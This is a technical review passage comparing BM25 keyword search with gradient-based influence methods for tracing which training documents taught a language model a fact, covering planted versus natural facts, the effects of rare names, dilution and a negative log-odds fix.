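Chang and colleagues ran the largest test. They wrote a template for each of 97 relations, producing prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and sampled 5,415 facts, balancing common and rare ones. They searched two collections for the source of each fact. One contains 19.6 million sentences from the openings of Wikipedia articles, where an average of 2.5 sentences state each fact. The other is C4, the web corpus on which they had trained their model. They compared BM25 with Gecko, a text-embedding model, and TrackStar, their own influence function.

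| Collection | Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.31 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90 |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83 |
| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54 |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11 |

The last column gives the results of the one-step training test described earlier, in percentage points, averaged over each method's top ten results.

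BM25 ranked a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 77% of facts in the Wikipedia sentences and 85% in C4, compared with about half for TrackStar. All the names in these queries are real, so keyword search can beat TrackStar without invented names. Gecko also beat TrackStar, doing about as well as BM25 without relying on exact word matches.

BM25 did better on C4 even though C4 has nearly 19 times as many passages. C4 probably offers more chances of a hit because its passages can be much longer than a sentence, the web repeats well-known facts many times, and a single supporting passage in the top ten is enough.

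The labels for the two collections also differ. The Wikipedia labels could favour a method that matches names, as in the Husain example, whereas a language model judged the C4 passages. BM25's lead over TrackStar was larger on C4, so name-based labels can't be the main reason for that lead, unless the language model also favoured passages that repeat the query's words.

Part of BM25's lead may come from the choice of queries. Chang and colleagues traced the correct answer to every question, including 1,592 that their model got wrong. This doesn't affect BM25, but for those questions TrackStar had to find the source of an answer that the model would not have given.

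Unlike well-chosen invented names, real names can also be ambiguous. One query is about which country Victoria Park is in. The expected answer is Australia, but the model's output was "United Kingdom", and TrackStar's top result for that output was a passage about the Victoria Park in London. A keyword search for the Australian park would have to rank documents about it above those about the London park, even though both contain the name.

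*DATE-LM* reports a smaller test on 285 natural facts from FTRACE-TREx. Each fact had ten supporting examples in a training set of 6,708, of which 5,000 were irrelevant to all the facts. BM25's recall@50 was 0.78 in the Pythia-1b test, 0.86 in the Llama 3.2 1B test and 0.87 in the Llama 3.1 8B test. The best gradient-based method for each model scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.26, respectively. The lowest gradient-based score was 0.013, from a method that compared the 8B model's gradients without scaling them to the same length. A random ranking would score about 0.007.

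BM25 doesn't use the model, so its scores should be the same for all three models. They probably differ because *DATE-LM* keeps only the queries that a model answers consistently over five runs, which leaves a different set of queries for each model.

Chang and colleagues describe the task as highly lexical and well suited to string matching, which agrees with the complaint about word overlap in *DATE-LM*. Critics make the same complaint about planted facts, but the sentences here come from Wikipedia.

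### Finding passages that change the answer

BM25 is much worse at finding the training data that affects a model's answer. The pattern Chang and colleagues found for Wikipedia sentences also holds in C4, where TrackStar's results raised the probability of the correct answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's did.

*DATE-LM* tested this by removing each method's top ten examples and retraining the model. It compared BM25 with LESS, a form of gradient similarity that accounts for how the training algorithm scales its updates. With BM25's choices removed, the three models still answered 49%, 36% and 39% of the queries correctly, compared with 37%, 30% and 29% when LESS's choices were removed. For the largest model, LESS's top 50 included less than 4% of the supporting examples, so its choices must have affected the answers mostly without stating the facts. The comparison has no control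 that removes random examples, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much of each drop comes from retraining on less data.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts, gave it the name of a subject and let it write a sentence. They then looked for the training passages that had most influenced that sentence. Their own method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model towards the sentence and another away from it, then ranks training passages by how differently the two copies predict them.

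There is no answer key for sentences that a model makes up, so Berdoz and colleagues measured influence directly. They trained the original model for one step on the top k passages and recorded the change in the probability of the sentence, ignoring its direction:

score = |probability before − probability after| / probability before

The table gives this score as a percentage, averaged over 25 sentences.

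| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 90.8 | 57.0 | 68.3 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 101.2 | 77.7 | 76.7 |

BM25 did best when each method supplied only one passage (k = 1), and DABGO did best at every larger value of k. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that BM25's lead at k = 1 comes from strong word overlap between the generated sentences and the training passages. Their results for literary style fit this explanation. When they looked for passages in a similar style, using a model trained on novels and other books, BM25 scored 103 at k = 10 and DABGO scored 355.

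Chang and colleagues' influence function easily beat BM25 at this kind of task, and the difference between the two studies' results may come from the queries. Chang and colleagues measured the probability of a short answer, such as the name of a country, while Berdoz and colleagues measured that of a whole sentence, including its names, dates and stock phrases. A training passage with much of the same wording will make such a sentence more likely, and keyword search is good at finding such passages. Berdoz and colleagues also left out the part of TrackStar that adapts it to a particular set of queries. Their experiment used only 25 sentences and did not test names separately, so it is weak evidence about names, but it does show that word overlap can help BM25 find influential text as well as text that states a fact.

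### A test in which BM25 falls behind

Sindlinger and colleagues report that BM25 did worse than influence functions at finding the sources of natural facts. They used 7,731 facts from the BEAR benchmark, each linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The benchmark words each fact in three ways and lists an average of about 32 possible answers. The researchers counted a fact as learned only if the model preferred the right answer in all three wordings, which guessing would achieve about once in 2,500 attempts.

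They trained one GPT-2-type model on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They kept only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences, to exclude those a model had little chance to learn. This left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

They then removed the evidence for every fact that a model had learned and trained a second model on the remaining text. They removed all sentences that mention both entities. They also removed sentences that mention only one, unless that entity appears in at least 30,000 sentences, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole corpus. In total, they removed 0.6% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2% of those in Wikipedia.

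As mentioned earlier, accuracy fell only slightly, by 3.7 percentage points on Common Corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia, but these net figures hide larger changes in both directions:

| Outcome | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 61 | 398 |
| Only the model with the full corpus correct | 52 | 261 |
| Only the model with the reduced corpus correct | 30 | 158 |
| Neither model correct | 458 | 2,404 |

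Sindlinger and colleagues treated the 52 and 261 facts that only the full model knew as attributable to the removed sentences, and used them to test the tracing methods. Some of these answers may have differed for other reasons, since there were also 30 and 158 facts that only the second model knew. Sindlinger and colleagues explain those gains by competition between answers. For example, with sentences about Warsaw gone, the model may be less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their training sentences in different orders, and each was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

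For each attributable fact, the tracing methods searched a fixed sample of five million sentences plus the sentences removed for that fact. A result counted as correct if it mentioned both entities. The best method, TrackStar, had a precision@10 of 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. These scores are far above chance, but the sample holds only about a thirtieth of the sentences in Common Corpus and a fortieth of those in Wikipedia. A search of the full corpus would include many more sentences that could outrank the correct ones.

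Most of the other results were related to the fact. When K-FAC searched Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame this on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. Other results expressed the same relation for a different entity, such as the capital of Germany when the query was about France.

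BM25 scored below the best influence function on both corpora because of how Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the sentences. They gave each sentence one score for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, then ranked by the difference. For BM25, this removes almost all the useful information. The queries "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" share every word except the last. BM25 adds up a separate score for each word, so the score for "Paris" cancels out and the difference depends only on whether the sentence mentions France or Germany. A sentence about wine from France then scores about as high as one that says where Paris is.

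An invented name would cancel out in the same way. In the earlier example, suppose the right answer is "Zorvane was founded in Paris" and the wrong one is "Zorvane was founded in Rome". The 12.2 points for "Zorvane" appear in both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes them. The planted source and the document about Citroën are each left with 3.9 points for "Paris". BM25's low scores in this test therefore don't show that real names are poor clues, because the scoring removes the subject's name as a clue whether it is real or invented.

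Influence functions keep more of the information because they compare whole sentences, and the gradient for "France" depends on the words before it. On facts, K-FAC and TrackStar gave similar results whether Sindlinger and colleagues used the difference or only the right answer. BM25 improved substantially with only the right answer, which supports their explanation. They report the right-answer results only in a plot, so the comparison below includes only the scores based on differences.

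BM25 would also have an advantage in an ordinary ranking, because the answer key counts any sentence that mentions both entities as correct, even one about a train from Warsaw to another city in Poland.

### Planted and natural results compared

The table below compares these results with the scores on planted facts from Akyürek and colleagues and Yu and colleagues. Where a study tested several gradient-based methods, the last column gives the best one with its usual scoring. EK-FAC is a refined version of K-FAC. The document counts for Akyürek and colleagues refer to the short lists they used for TracIn.

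| Study | Type of fact | Documents searched | Sources per fact | Metric | BM25 | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Planted | Sources plus up to 300 | 62 | MRR | 0.88 | 1.00 (TracIn) |
| Yu and colleagues, functions | Planted | 50 | 1 | Recall@1 | About 1.00 | About 0.90 (TRAK) |
| Yu and colleagues, functions | Planted | 2,500 | 50 | Recall@50 | About 1.00 | 0.45 (EK-FAC) |
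| Akyürek and colleagues | Natural | Sources plus up to 300 | 83 | MRR | 0.78 | 0.62 (TracIn) |
| *DATE-LM*, three models | Natural | 6,708 | 10 | Recall@50 | 0.78 to 0.87 | 0.17 to 0.26 (gradient similarity or LESS) |
| *DATE-LM*, three models | Natural | 6,708 | 10 | MRR | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.32 to 0.47 (gradient similarity or LESS) |
| Chang and colleagues, Wikipedia sentences | Natural | 19.6 million | 2.5 | MRR | 0.59 | 0.37 (TrackStar) |
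| Chang and colleagues, C4 | Natural | 365 million | Not counted | MRR | 0.69 | 0.34 (TrackStar) |
| Sindlinger and colleagues, Common Corpus | Natural | 5 million plus sources | At least 10 | Precision@10 on differences | Below 0.35 | 0.35 (TrackStar) |
| Sindlinger and colleagues, Wikipedia | Natural | 5 million plus sources | At least 10 | Precision@10 on differences | Below 0.26 | 0.26 (TrackStar) |

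Most rows compare BM25 and the gradient-based method fairly, because both ran on the same queries and documents. The rows from Sindlinger and colleagues are an exception, because their scoring puts BM25 at a disadvantage it would not have in an ordinary search. TracIn's perfect score on planted facts is an upper bound.

Comparing one row with another is harder. MRR, recall and precision measure different things, so the gap between a recall of 1.00 on planted facts and an MRR of 0.59 on natural ones isn't a 41-point loss. Even scores on the same metric can be hard to compare, because MRR rises with the number of documents that could supply the first hit. This is probably one reason BM25 did better in the natural-fact test by Akyürek and colleagues than on Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, even though both tests use sentences from the same kind of Wikipedia text.

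Three comparisons come closer to matching planted facts with natural ones. Akyürek and colleagues used the same metric and the same version of BM25 on both, and BM25's MRR was 10 points higher on the planted facts. The source counts, 62 and 83, aren't directly comparable, because the second includes separate versions of the same sentence with different parts hidden, and the scoring merges these versions.

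A second comparison is between Yu and colleagues' test with 50 documents per function and *DATE-LM*'s rerun of FTRACE. Both report recall@50 in collections of a few thousand documents. Yu and colleagues' measure is stricter, because a perfect score requires all of the top 50 results to be supporting documents, while in *DATE-LM* only ten supporting examples need to appear in the top 50. BM25 still scored 13 to 22 points higher on the planted facts.

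The third comparison uses Yu and colleagues' retraining experiment on FTRACE-TREx, in which BM25's selection contained 76% of the supporting examples. They used a similar measure for planted facts, and BM25 scored about 100% on it, a difference of 24 points.

### How much the names could explain

In these three comparisons, BM25 scores 10 to 24 points higher on planted facts. This is consistent with inflation, but the documents differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to invented names. Yu and colleagues' planted documents are over 100 words long and deal with a single function, while the natural sources are single sentences that often state several facts. In their test without distractors, every document that names a function also teaches what it returns. Adding distractors lowered BM25's recall only slightly, so competition from similar phrasing alone accounts for only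 a few points.

Invented names explain even less about which method does best. BM25 leads in all the natural-fact rows except the two from Sindlinger and colleagues, whose scoring removes the subject's name. In the planted-fact rows, it leads in both tests by Yu and colleagues and trails in the one by Akyürek and colleagues. If its lead depended on invented names, BM25 should tend to lead on planted facts and trail on natural ones.

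BM25's lead over gradient-based methods is also not consistently larger on planted facts. In the two recall@50 tests, BM25 was 55 points ahead of the best gradient-based method on planted facts and 55 to 69 points ahead on natural ones. The models and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but these results don't suggest that planting widens the gap. Other features of a test can matter more than whether its facts are planted. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, BM25's lead was only about 10 points with one document per function instead of 50. With 50 documents per function and distractors, their modified scoring raised the recall of simple gradient similarity from 0.01 to 1.00, although the invented names were the same.

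Gradient-based methods also scored higher on planted facts in both comparisons where this can be checked. TracIn's MRR was 1.00 on planted facts and 0.62 on natural ones. EK-FAC's recall@50 was 0.45 on planted facts, compared with at most 0.26 for the methods in *DATE-LM*. Planted facts may therefore be easier for both keyword search and gradient-based methods, either because rare names help both or because the documents are simpler.

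The difference between planted and natural facts is also smaller than some differences within natural text. In an example from outside fact tracing, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tests whether a method can match each of 1,375 answers about scientific papers to the passage that supports it. BM25 ranked the right passage first for 89% of the answers in the half that shared the most words with their passages, 49% in the other half, and 30% in the quarter that shared the fewest.

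Answers with few shared words may be harder for any method to match, which would explain some of that drop. BM25 and a language model that chose its own sources both scored 89% in the half with more shared words. In the other half, the language model fell 25 points to 64% and BM25 fell 39 points, which suggests that about 14 points of BM25's drop came from its reliance on wording. This is a rough estimate from a different task, but it falls within the range of differences between planted and natural facts.

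Word overlap therefore predicts BM25's performance better than whether a fact is real or invented. The natural facts in FTRACE-TREx come from encyclopedia sentences that usually name both the subject and the answer, as most planted documents do. When *DATE-LM* changed the answers but not the subjects' names in training examples about real entities, BM25's recall@50 fell to between 0.24 and 0.31, and gradient-based methods overtook it. BM25's performance on a particular corpus is easier to predict from how often the documents repeat the queries' words than from its score on either kind of benchmark.

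## Do rare names also help gradient-based methods?

Gradient-based methods also scored higher on planted facts than on natural ones, and rare names are one possible reason. A gradient depends on the words in a text, so two texts that share a name can have similar gradients even if only one of them states the fact. How much this helps depends on which model layers a method uses and how it adds up the gradient over a document.

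### Gradient similarity as a sum over pairs of tokens

Most of a language model's parameters belong to linear layers. For each token in a text, a linear layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix to produce an output. Each token also has an error vector e, which measures how the loss would change if that output changed. The token's contribution to the layer's gradient is a grid with e_i × a_j in row i and column j. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) expresses the gradient of a whole text as the sum of these grids over its tokens.

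Gradient similarity multiplies the matching entries of two gradients and adds up the products. For one token from each text, the products e_i × a_j × e′_i × a′_j add up to (e · e′) × (a · a′), where the dot stands for the usual product of two vectors. For two whole texts, the result is:

gradient similarity = sum over all pairs of tokens of (e · e′) × (a · a′)

A pair of tokens therefore raises the score only if their inputs and errors are both similar. The input reflects the token itself and, in later layers, the words around it. The error reflects what the model has to predict from that point on. A query's loss usually covers only the answer, but the subject's name still has an error vector because the model uses the name to predict the answer.

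The formula is simplest in the embedding layer, where the model looks up a vector for each token. The layer's matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, so its input is effectively a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. The product a · a′ is then 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones, even if they are synonyms. Only tokens that occur in both texts contribute. (Many models use the same matrix again to score possible next tokens, and that use brings in other tokens as well.)

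In the earlier example, the query "Zorvane was founded in Paris" shares "Zorvane" and "Paris" with its planted source, and "was", "founded", "in" and "Paris" with the document about Citroën. Each shared token adds e · e′ to the score, with no extra weight for rare tokens. But the model can't answer the query without using the name, so "Zorvane" should have a large error vector in the query and in any document where the answer follows the name. A single shared name can then outweigh several shared common words.

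### A curvature correction can favour rare words

Influence functions give rare words extra weight through the curvature correction. Suppose, as a simplification, that each word has its own parameter, and that a document's gradient is 1 for every word it contains and 0 for every other word. If n of the N documents contain a word, the curvature for that word is its average squared gradient, n/N. An influence function divides by the curvature, so each shared word adds N/n to the score. BM25 adds roughly the logarithm of N/n.

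In practice, researchers add a small constant, called damping, to every curvature to keep the division stable. The table uses the word counts from the earlier example and a damping constant of 0.01.

| Word | Documents containing it, out of one million | BM25 weight | Influence weight, no damping | Influence weight, damping 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorvane | 5 | 12.2 | 200,000 | 100 |
| Bull | 10,000 | 4.6 | 100 | 50 |
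| Paris | 20,000 | 3.9 | 50 | 33 |
| was | 500,000 | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |

Without damping, the invented name has 4,000 times the weight of "Paris" and almost entirely determines the ranking. Damping reduces that ratio to three, about the same as in BM25. It also caps the weight at 100, so a name in 500 documents would have nearly the same weight as a name in five.

In real models, however, the correction applies to directions in the model's parameters, and a rare direction need not correspond to a rare word. The correction also boosts the small gradients left by common words that the model predicts easily. Grosse and colleagues say the overall effect is to make most directions "roughly equally important".

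Language models also split unfamiliar names into pieces. Suppose a model splits "Zorvane" into "Zor" and "vane", and each piece occurs in 20,000 documents because other words contain it. Without damping, each piece adds 50, so the whole name adds 100 instead of 200,000. BM25 treats the name as one word, so the name still adds 12.2. Later layers can combine the pieces into a representation of the name, but a match there depends on what the model has learned, not on the tokens being identical.

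Finally, researchers rarely apply a curvature correction to the embedding layer, where the match is exact. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, consider influence functions infeasible there because the layer is too large. Grosse and colleagues also left it out, using only the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately and hold most of the model's parameters.

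### Evidence from the embedding layer

The embedding layer works well for gradient similarity without the correction. TracIn and internal representations both did best on natural facts when they used this layer alone. The result for TracIn surprised Akyürek and colleagues, because most earlier work had used only the last layer. They conclude that much of the success of internal representations comes from similar wording. They are more cautious about drawing the same conclusion for TracIn, because the error vectors that reach the embedding layer have passed back through the whole model and carry information about context. Since the facts were natural, the test shows that matching tokens can help without invented names.

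Yeh and colleagues studied the same layer in more detail in text classifiers. Their method is TracIn restricted to the embedding layer, so its score is a sum over shared words. They removed the training examples that ranked highest for a test sentence, retrained the model ten times and measured how far the model's score for the correct class fell. For comparison, they also scored training examples by word overlap, giving rarer words more weight as in keyword search, and multiplied the result by the similarity of the errors at the model's output.

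| Method | Toxic comments | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer, ten strongest words per text | 0.099 | 0.174 | 0.198 |
| Word overlap | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.004 |
| Last layer | 0.013 | 0.021 | −0.006 |

Larger numbers mean the removed examples mattered more. Word overlap had half to two-thirds of the embedding layer's effect on toxic comments and news topics, where single words reveal a lot about the class. It had almost no effect on sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another and a single "not" can reverse the answer. The embedding layer did best on this task too, so its gradients must contain more than a list of shared words.

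An example from the toxic comments shows both effects. A training sentence and two test sentences all contained the words "lazy" and "end". For the first test sentence, which called someone "too lazy to remember anything", "lazy" contributed 7.6 of the score's 9.2 points. For the second, which mentioned "the lazy days of summer" and then urged the reader to end their life, "lazy" contributed only 0.25 of 3.45 points and "end" contributed 3.12. One shared word can therefore dominate the score, but which one depends on how the sentences use the words.

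Yeh and colleagues also restricted the search to the 5,000 training sentences, out of 50,000, that shared the fewest words with the test sentence. The embedding layer's effect fell to 0.018, still three times the last layer's. The remaining effect came from tokens that nearly all texts share, such as start and end markers, and it disappeared when the researchers left these out. The models were small and none of the tasks involved tracing facts, but a model's answer should depend especially strongly on an invented name.

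Outside the embedding layer, matching words seems to matter less as models grow. Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For a query about making paperclips, one of the most influential texts for the smallest model was the word "paper" repeated many times. For the largest model, the top texts were about the dangers of advanced AI, which matched the query's theme. Within the largest model, the influential texts tended to share words with the query in the lowest and highest layers, and to cover related topics in the middle layers.

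Rare names can also help a gradient-based method before it computes any gradients. Computing gradients for a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, so Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a version of BM25 to choose the 10,000 most promising texts and ranked only those. They warn that this step significantly biases the results. If the query contained an invented name, this step would put nearly all the planted documents on the list.

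### The same names in a different order

If shared names were enough to produce a high score, the order of the names in a document wouldn't matter. Grosse and colleagues used invented names to test whether it does. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the answer "Zorald Pfaff". They wrote sentences the model had never seen and calculated how much each would influence the answer if it were in the training data.

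Reworded sentences with the same meaning kept their influence as long as "Zorald Pfaff" came after the other information. Influence fell to almost zero when the name was missing. It also fell considerably in sentences such as "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", which contain the same names and state the same fact in the opposite order. BM25 ignores word order, so it would score such a sentence as high as the original.

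The reversed sentences kept a little influence. Deleting the phrase about the first president didn't change it, so it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone. A shared name therefore gives a document some influence, but much less than a sentence that introduces the name in the right place. A second query, about an invented substance called Gleem, showed the same pattern, as did versions with real names.

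The formula for gradient similarity helps explain the result. In the query, the model reads about Astrobia and has to predict Zorald Pfaff. In the reversed sentence, it reads the name and has to predict the rest. The inputs and the errors have effectively changed places, so neither product is large. Grosse and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The lower layers represent words the model has already read and the upper layers form its predictions, so an update to one doesn't carry over to the other. They didn't use gradients from the embedding layer, where the shared tokens would have matched exactly, so the test may understate how much a name helps methods that include those gradients.

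A low score for a reversed sentence may be correct. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and they relate this to the influence results. A reversed document states the fact but may not teach the model to give the answer. An answer key that lists it as a supporting document would then penalise an influence function for ranking it low. But Grosse and colleagues note that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, so a model might apply what it learns from one word order to another in ways that their method can't detect.

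### CATT, a benchmark with unmistakable names

If rare names helped gradient-based methods as much as they help BM25, these methods should do well on the functions that Yu and colleagues planted for their benchmark, CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark). Each invented symbol is a single token, so no name splits into common pieces. In the version with distractors, each supporting document has a distractor that gives the same value for a different function.

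CATT changes one property of the training data at a time, so that a drop in a method's score has an identifiable cause. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version of the data three times, with the documents in a different order each time. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The table gives recall at k for 50 functions, where k is the number of supporting documents per function.

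| Method | 1 document | 10 documents | 50 documents | 1 document, with distractors | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, less compression | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
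| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Internal representations | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BM25's decline to 0.89 with distractors probably comes from another rare word, the number in the query. A query might ask for a function's output when the input is 67. No supporting document uses that input, but about one distractor in 100 does. The number is therefore rarer than the function's name, so BM25 gives it more weight.

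TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents rose from 1 to 50. Compression caused much of that fall. TRAK reduces each gradient to a shorter list of numbers, 4,000 in the standard version. With a list of about 127,000 numbers, recall at 50 documents was 0.51. Grosse and colleagues had warned that this kind of compression might work badly after a curvature correction, because no small set of directions stands out.

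Most other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. On the sorting rules, none exceeded 0.32 with its usual scoring, while BM25 found every supporting document. The number of facts mattered less than the number of documents or the presence of distractors, although with ten documents per function, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 with 50 functions to 0.22 with 100.

The distractors test the role of names most directly, because a supporting document has the right function's symbol, while a distractor has the right format but the wrong symbol. Given one of each for the same query, BM25 ranked the supporting document higher 99% of the time. The gradient-based methods did so 30% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Some of the models had learned the functions imperfectly, with average accuracy between 78% and 99% in this version, but not badly enough to explain recall near zero.

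These CATT results leave out gradients from the embedding layer, where a shared name produces an exact match. Yu and colleagues trained the embedding rows for the new symbols along with the LoRA matrices, because the symbols needed vectors of their own, but they used only the LoRA matrices when they computed gradients for tracing. Identical symbols still give the first of the remaining layers similar inputs, but all the other pairs of tokens in the two texts also affect the result. The benchmark shows that invented names don't guarantee success for gradient-based methods in general, but it doesn't test the version that Akyürek and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues found most effective.

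### Dilution and the negative log-odds fix

The usual scoring hides evidence in the gradients. A supporting document has about 240 tokens, but only a few of them state the function's value. A gradient-based method normally averages over all the tokens, so the irrelevant ones outweigh the relevant ones, an effect Yu and colleagues call dilution.

The factor 1 − p makes dilution worse because, as explained earlier, it shrinks the gradients of the tokens that state the fact. For a document with T tokens, the usual score is:

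score = (1/T) × sum over tokens of (1 − p) × s

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token, and s measures how well the gradient for predicting that token matches the query when the loss is the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)). The ordinary loss multiplies each s by 1 − p.

Suppose five tokens state the value, each with s = 10 and p = 0.99. The other 235 have p = 0.5 and random values of s, positive or negative and typically about 1 in size. Before the division by T, the five relevant tokens add 5 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.5 to the score, while the others typically add or subtract about 7.7, so the ranking is mostly noise. With the negative log-odds loss, the relevant tokens add 50 and the others typically add or subtract about 15. Averaging only the ten highest values of s gives this document a score of about 6, compared with about 2 for a document that doesn't state the fact.

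Yu and colleagues made both changes, separately and then together. The table shows recall for simple gradient similarity on one model, with 50 documents per function and distractors.

| Loss | Average over all tokens | Average over the ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Without distractors, changing the loss was enough to raise recall from 0.11 to 1.00. Selecting tokens becomes necessary with distractors because they have only about 12 tokens each. Averaging over all tokens divides a long document's score by a much larger number than a distractor's, which favours the distractors. Summing the negative log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised gradient similarity's average recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85.

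TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query, whatever names the documents contained. This happened because TRAK, which already uses log-odds internally, then multiplies each document's score by the average of 1 − p to return to the ordinary loss. This multiplier was about 0.17 to 0.20 for distractors and less than 0.01 for supporting documents, which the model had nearly memorised.

The fix didn't help every method much. TrackStar's average recall with distractors rose only from 0.03 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues suspect that scaling gradients to the same length, as TrackStar does, also favours short documents, but they haven't checked this.

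### The answer may be the more useful invented name

The corrected scores don't seem to depend much on the function's name. Yu and colleagues counted the kinds of token found at the ten positions in each document that scored highest for gradient similarity. With the negative log-odds loss and no distractors, the symbol for the function's value appeared 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance. No other kind of token, including the function's name, exceeded 1.4 times the chance rate.

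In CATT, the value's symbol is also an invented name, and it is almost as revealing as the function's name. Each function has a different value, so the symbol occurs only in the documents about that function and in the distractors written to match them. Without distractors, a method could reach perfect recall by matching the answer alone.

Distractors also contain the value's symbol, but only once, while a supporting document demonstrates the function on four inputs and repeats the value several times. An average over the ten highest-scoring tokens could therefore favour the supporting document even if the scores did not depend on which function the document was about. The rise to 1.00 shows that the corrected gradients contain a strong signal, but it does not show that the signal links the function to its value.

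The sorting rules fit this explanation. All the rules share two answers, Birch and Cedar, so the answer can't identify the rule. The same changes raised EK-FAC's average recall from 0.19 to 0.55 and gradient similarity's from 0.04 to 0.31, both far below the near-perfect scores on functions. But the models also learned the rules less well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer. A better test would be a version of CATT in which many functions return the same value and distractors repeat that value as often as the supporting documents do.

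### Why TracIn was perfect on an earlier benchmark

TracIn did poorly on CATT but achieved a perfect MRR on the made-up facts of Akyürek and colleagues. Both benchmarks use invented names, so the names can't explain the difference, which most likely comes from where each study measured the loss.

Akyürek and colleagues trained their model to fill in a missing name in a short sentence and computed the loss only on that name, so no other text diluted each example's gradient. They also scaled all gradients to the same length, which offsets much of the effect of the factor 1 − p.

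In CATT, the loss covers every token of a much longer document. Scaling enlarges the whole gradient equally, so the answer's share of it stays small. A version of TracIn with scaled gradients reached a recall of at most 0.41 on the functions, not much better than the version without scaling. When Yu and colleagues switched to the negative log-odds loss, which restores the gradient at the answer, both versions reached 1.00 without distractors, even though they still averaged over whole documents.

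Other differences may have contributed. Akyürek and colleagues selected the best combination of layers and could include the embedding layer, which CATT leaves out. They also ranked short lists of candidates, a large share of which were correct. Neither study varies these features one at a time, but together they make TracIn's perfect score a poor guide to its performance on long documents, with or without invented names.

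### The fix on real facts

Yu and colleagues also tested the negative log-odds loss on natural facts, in the retraining experiment on FTRACE-TREx. They chose 50 facts that a small version of mT5 had learned during further training. For each method, they removed the training examples it ranked highest for these facts and retrained the model. A model retrained on all the data answered 86% of the queries correctly, and the table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below that after each removal. The last column shows the average share of a fact's supporting examples that were among the 11,522 removed.

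| Method | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Supporting examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, usual scoring | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, negative log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, usual scoring | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds | 18 | 28 | 44 | 27% |
| Gradient similarity, usual scoring | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% |
| Gradient similarity, negative log-odds | 8 | 22 | 22 | 17% |
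| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% |

Changing the loss helped all three gradient-based methods at every size. It helped TRAK most, raising its effect at the largest size from 8 to 40 points. BM25's selections had less effect than those of any corrected method, but its figures are less certain because they average two or three retrained models instead of eight.

Selecting the ten highest-scoring tokens made little further difference here, at most six points in either direction. These examples are single sentences and the loss covers only the answer, so there is much less irrelevant text than in CATT's documents.

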